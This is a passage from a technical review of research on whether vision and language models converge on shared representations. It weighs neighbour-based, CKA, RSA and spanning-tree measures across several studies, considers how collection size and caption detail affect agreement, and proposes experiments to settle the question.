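In the small collection, both models list the same ten cars because there are no others. In the large collection, one model might list ten cars photographed from the same angle while the other lists ten of the same make. If k, the length of each list, grows in proportion to the collection, both lists again contain every car, and the disagreement disappears from the score.

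Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tried this with real models in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but looked for neighbours in much larger collections, up to 15 million captioned pictures from the web. They first removed near-identical pictures and repeated captions, which would have produced trivial matches. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k set to 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k set to 1. When k was always 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable.

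Not every score collapses in a larger collection. With k set to 1 and collections of up to a million, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45. The drop between pictures and captions persisted when Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers again for each collection size, tried other models, and replaced Wikipedia's captions with descriptions averaging 478 words. The longer descriptions raised the scores but didn't prevent the drop. Scores between text and video or audio also dropped as collections grew to 100,000.

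Among a million Wikipedia pairs, more capable language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 when k was 10, but the trend returned when k was 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original trend reflected coarse overlap. They apply the same argument to Gröger and colleagues, whose "local" neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the collection.

Still, the models share more than broad categories. In the car example, each doubling of a large collection would halve the score. Shi and colleagues measured the actual rate on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs:

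| Type of pair | Score after each doubling, as a share of the previous score |
|---|---|
| Language models differing only in random seed | 99% |
| Two vision models | 86% |
| A vision model and a language model | 67% |
| Chance | 50% |

Representations of pictures and captions agree on more than categories, but they don't agree fully. Even the score of 0.008 among 15 million is about 12,000 times the chance level, although near-duplicates may account for some of that. When Koepke and colleagues inspected examples with k set to 1, most of the matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. They also note that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score far above chance but below 1% isn't evidence that the representations are the same.

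### Captions that fit many pictures

The original test pairs each picture with one caption, but a picture can have many captions, and a caption such as "town hall" fits thousands of pictures. To see how this affects the score, Koepke and colleagues used one collection with 12 generated pictures for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph. The score with k set to 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added pictures per prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions per photograph.

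The score would fall here even if the models agreed, so the drop doesn't show another collapse. A picture's closest neighbours are now likely to be the 11 others generated from the same prompt, which can fill all ten places in its list. The language model has only one copy of that prompt, so the prompt's ten neighbours must be other prompts. The two lists could then have nothing in common even if both models arranged the prompts identically. CKA and RSA, which compare all pairs, hardly changed as the number of pictures per prompt grew, with CKA staying between 0.63 and 0.66.

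Koepke and colleagues therefore interpret the two drops differently. They treat the drop in larger collections as evidence about the representations, because scores fall little for pairs of models with the same type of input. They attribute the drop with extra captions to a limitation of the neighbour score, which doesn't separate disagreement from differences in how many items match each other. This distinction is sensible, and it means the many-to-many experiment shouldn't count against convergence.

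### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues predicted that agreement would keep rising as language models improved. To check, Koepke and colleagues returned to the original 1,024 pairs and tested 55 language models, of which 19 came from the original study and 36 were more recent. They fitted a straight line to the original models, predicting agreement with DINOv2 from a benchmark score, and tested whether it also fitted the recent ones. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the group's average, and negative for worse ones:

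| Benchmark | R² for original models | R² for recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, the recent models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off or fell instead of following the line. Fine-tuning for chat or reasoning doesn't explain this, because recent models without such training didn't follow the line either. Calibrated CKA and RSA gave worse results for the hypothesis, with negative values on all six benchmarks.

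A negative R² rules out the old trend line, but not a slower rise. The choice of benchmark also matters, since a model could get much better at arithmetic without learning anything new about what Wikipedia's pictures show. The main limitation is that only the language models improved. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2 they used, but they left scaling the vision and language models together to future work. If DINOv2 limits the agreement, better language models can't raise it.

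### Agreement within and between categories

Koepke and colleagues then used ImageNet, whose labels make it possible to separate broad categories from details. They had a Gemini model write captions of several lengths for each picture, from under 15 words to over 1,000, and compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. They used agreement between pairs of vision models as a ceiling:

| Measure | Vision–language agreement as a share of the vision ceiling |
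|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pictures | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |

CKA is higher because it depends mostly on a few large directions of variation. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when only the three largest directions were kept, and 0.55 when all were included. Those three directions accounted for about 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding the smaller directions barely lowered the agreement between two vision models or two language models, so they weren't just noise.

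They conclude that the two types of model share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. RSA within classes fits this conclusion rather badly, since it is much closer to the ceiling than RSA over all pictures. The overall figure is also a weaker measure of fine detail than it seems. With 15 pictures from each of 1,000 classes, fewer than one pair in a thousand comes from a single class. The 51–58% therefore depends almost entirely on how far apart the models place particular pictures of different things, such as one spaniel and one teapot. Huh and colleagues had doubted that such distances were worth comparing.

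Agreement was higher when the researchers averaged the pictures in each class before comparing classes, with an RSA of 0.79 between vision and language models, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So the models' representations match fairly well in how classes relate and in how pictures within a class relate. They match least in how individual pictures relate across classes, so "coarse but not fine" doesn't quite describe the pattern.

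### Could missing information explain the gap?

The best defence of convergence is that a picture and its caption never contain the same information. A language model can't group cars by angle if the captions don't mention it. Huh and colleagues allowed for this from the start, but left open whether it matters in practice.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that information missing from captions explains only part of the disagreement between vision and language models. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. On 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, longer captions raised the RSA score between vision and language models from 0.48 to 0.64, while pairs of language models scored between 0.92 and 0.99.

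One good defense is that the extra words may have had little influence. The researchers represented each caption as the average over its tokens, so five words about a car's angle contribute only about 1% of the average for a 500-word caption. The gains might stop because averaging dilutes each new detail, even if the language model encodes it.

The other possibility is that the ceilings are too high. Two language models can read the same caption, and two vision models can see the same pixels, but a vision model and a language model receive different inputs. A fairer comparison would give two language models captions that different people wrote for the same picture. If their agreement fell to the level found between vision and language models, the gap would come from differences between descriptions rather than between vision and language.

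Noise is another possible explanation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* found that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as expected if they had too few examples to represent rare words precisely. Fine distinctions between pictures may also be rare in training data. If so, agreement about them should improve with more data, although the levelling off among recent language models does not yet show this.

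### Coarse and fine agreement among language models

Comparing language models with each other largely avoids the problem of missing information, because both can read exactly the same sentences. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including GPT-2 variants and newer Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They adapted RSA to count only nearby pairs of sentences. For each model, they ranked all the pairs by distance, kept those in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in either model, and correlated the ranks:

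| Neighbours counted, as a share of all sentences | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 100% (ordinary RSA) | 0.53 |

The models agreed much better about the overall arrangement of sentences than about which of several close sentences was closest. Part of this difference may come from how the correlation is calculated. Correlations usually shrink when the data cover a narrower range, just as height predicts weight less well among people of nearly the same height. Keeping pairs that are close in either model also lowers the correlation, because it includes pairs that only one model places close together and leaves out pairs that both place far apart. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern with weights that declined gradually with distance, which avoids the sharp cut-off but not the narrower range. Applying the method to two copies of one model, trained from different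 random starts, would show how much of the drop occurs even when models differ only in their starting points.

They also defined "local" by language instead of distance, measuring ordinary RSA within groups of 50 sentences that had something in common. The correlation was 0.48 among sentences from different groups, 0.50 among paraphrases of one sentence, and 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different words. Since paraphrases have the same meaning, the models' agreement there must have come from differences in wording or grammar. Lists of made-up words still gave 0.31, so some agreement doesn't depend on meaning.

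Another test gave one model the original sentences and the other a changed version. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely affected the correlation. Changing whether something happened, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle", cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. The shared geometry seems to reflect negation much more than who did what to whom, although the negation test also changed the words, while the role test only reordered them.

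These correlations are well below the 0.94 to 0.98 that Koepke and colleagues found within ImageNet classes for language models reading the same captions. Koepke and colleagues chose the best layers for each pair of models, while Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last layer throughout and included models of very different designs. Estimates of how much language models agree can therefore vary considerably, even with the same measure and identical text.

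### Ordering the hypotheses by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict arises because researchers test claims of different strength. If two models assign the same distance to every pair of inputs, they also order those distances the same way. They therefore rank each input's neighbours the same way, which gives each input the same ten nearest neighbours in both models. None of the reverse implications holds, so shared neighbours are only weak evidence of shared distances.

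Vision models and language models differ mostly in how they order distances. If they differed only by an order-preserving stretch of the distances, CKA would be lower but every input would keep the same neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested for such stretching by fitting one model's squared distances to another's. Allowing any order-preserving stretch, instead of only rescaling and shifting, explained about 0.1% or less of the typical difference between a vision model and a language model.

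*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models share relations across the whole collection of inputs, but not distances. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. After calibration, more capable vision and language models shared more of these links and more nearest neighbours. The agreement on links weakened when a shared link also had to have a similar length in both models.

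The spanning tree gives little separate evidence about global structure. Every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but showed no established trend with model size. The test of length can be very strict. At the middle of the three settings that You and colleagues highlight, a 1% difference between two lengths removes almost two thirds of the credit.

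Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. Calibrating the best score over all layers changed the trend in CKA along one family of language models from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they studied. But these trends are fragile, so global convergence remains an open question. For the BLOOMZ family, leaving out a step that limits extreme activations changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in the neighbour score from 0.84 to −0.92.

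The ordering applies neatly only to exact agreement. A CKA of 0.8 doesn't guarantee a high neighbour score. Two models can roughly match on all distances but differ on almost every close comparison, as the language models seem to do.

### What "local" and "global" mean

Researchers use the same two words for quite different comparisons:

| Study | Local or fine | Global or coarse | Where they found more convergence or agreement |
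|---|---|---|---|
| Gröger and colleagues | Nearest 1% or so | All similarities | Local |
| Koepke and colleagues | Ten nearest among millions | Nearest 1% | Coarse |
| You and colleagues | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree | Both, if lengths don't have to match |
| Wu and Khosla, by distance | Order of distances among nearby pairs | Order of all distances | Global |
| Wu and Khosla, by language | Sentences with a shared property | Sentences from different groups | Similar in most cases |

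What Gröger and colleagues call "local" is what Koepke and colleagues call "coarse", so their results don't conflict on this point. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement rises with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked how high it is at each scale.

The statistical model in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* suggests how both results could be true. It assumes that different models assign the same attributes to an object but weight them differently and add different noise. A bicycle and a motorcycle share many attributes, so they would be close in every model. But the weights and noise could affect which of two similar motorcycles is closer to the bicycle, so the answer could vary between models.

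### An experiment that could decide

Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how agreement changes with model size for neighbourhoods that cover different shares of the collection. A decisive test would need vision and language models in several sizes, trained on the same data within each family, and several million pictures with detailed captions. Researchers would choose the layers and preprocessing in advance, then measure agreement among the nearest 1%, the nearest 0.01% and the nearest ten neighbours. As both models grow, all three scores should rise if the models are converging in detail, but only the 1% score should rise if they are converging only in outline.

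The comparison would also need the fairer ceiling, the score between two language models that read different people's captions of the same picture. If the fine-grained scores were flat there too, the captions would be the likely cause, and the result wouldn't count against convergence between vision and language.

Koepke and colleagues propose testing captions by turning a picture into text and rebuilding it from the text alone. If the rebuilt picture lost a detail such as a car's angle, even with a thousand words of text, a language model reading that text couldn't have matched a vision model on that detail. If the picture came back intact and the models still gave it different nearest neighbours, missing information could no longer explain the gap.
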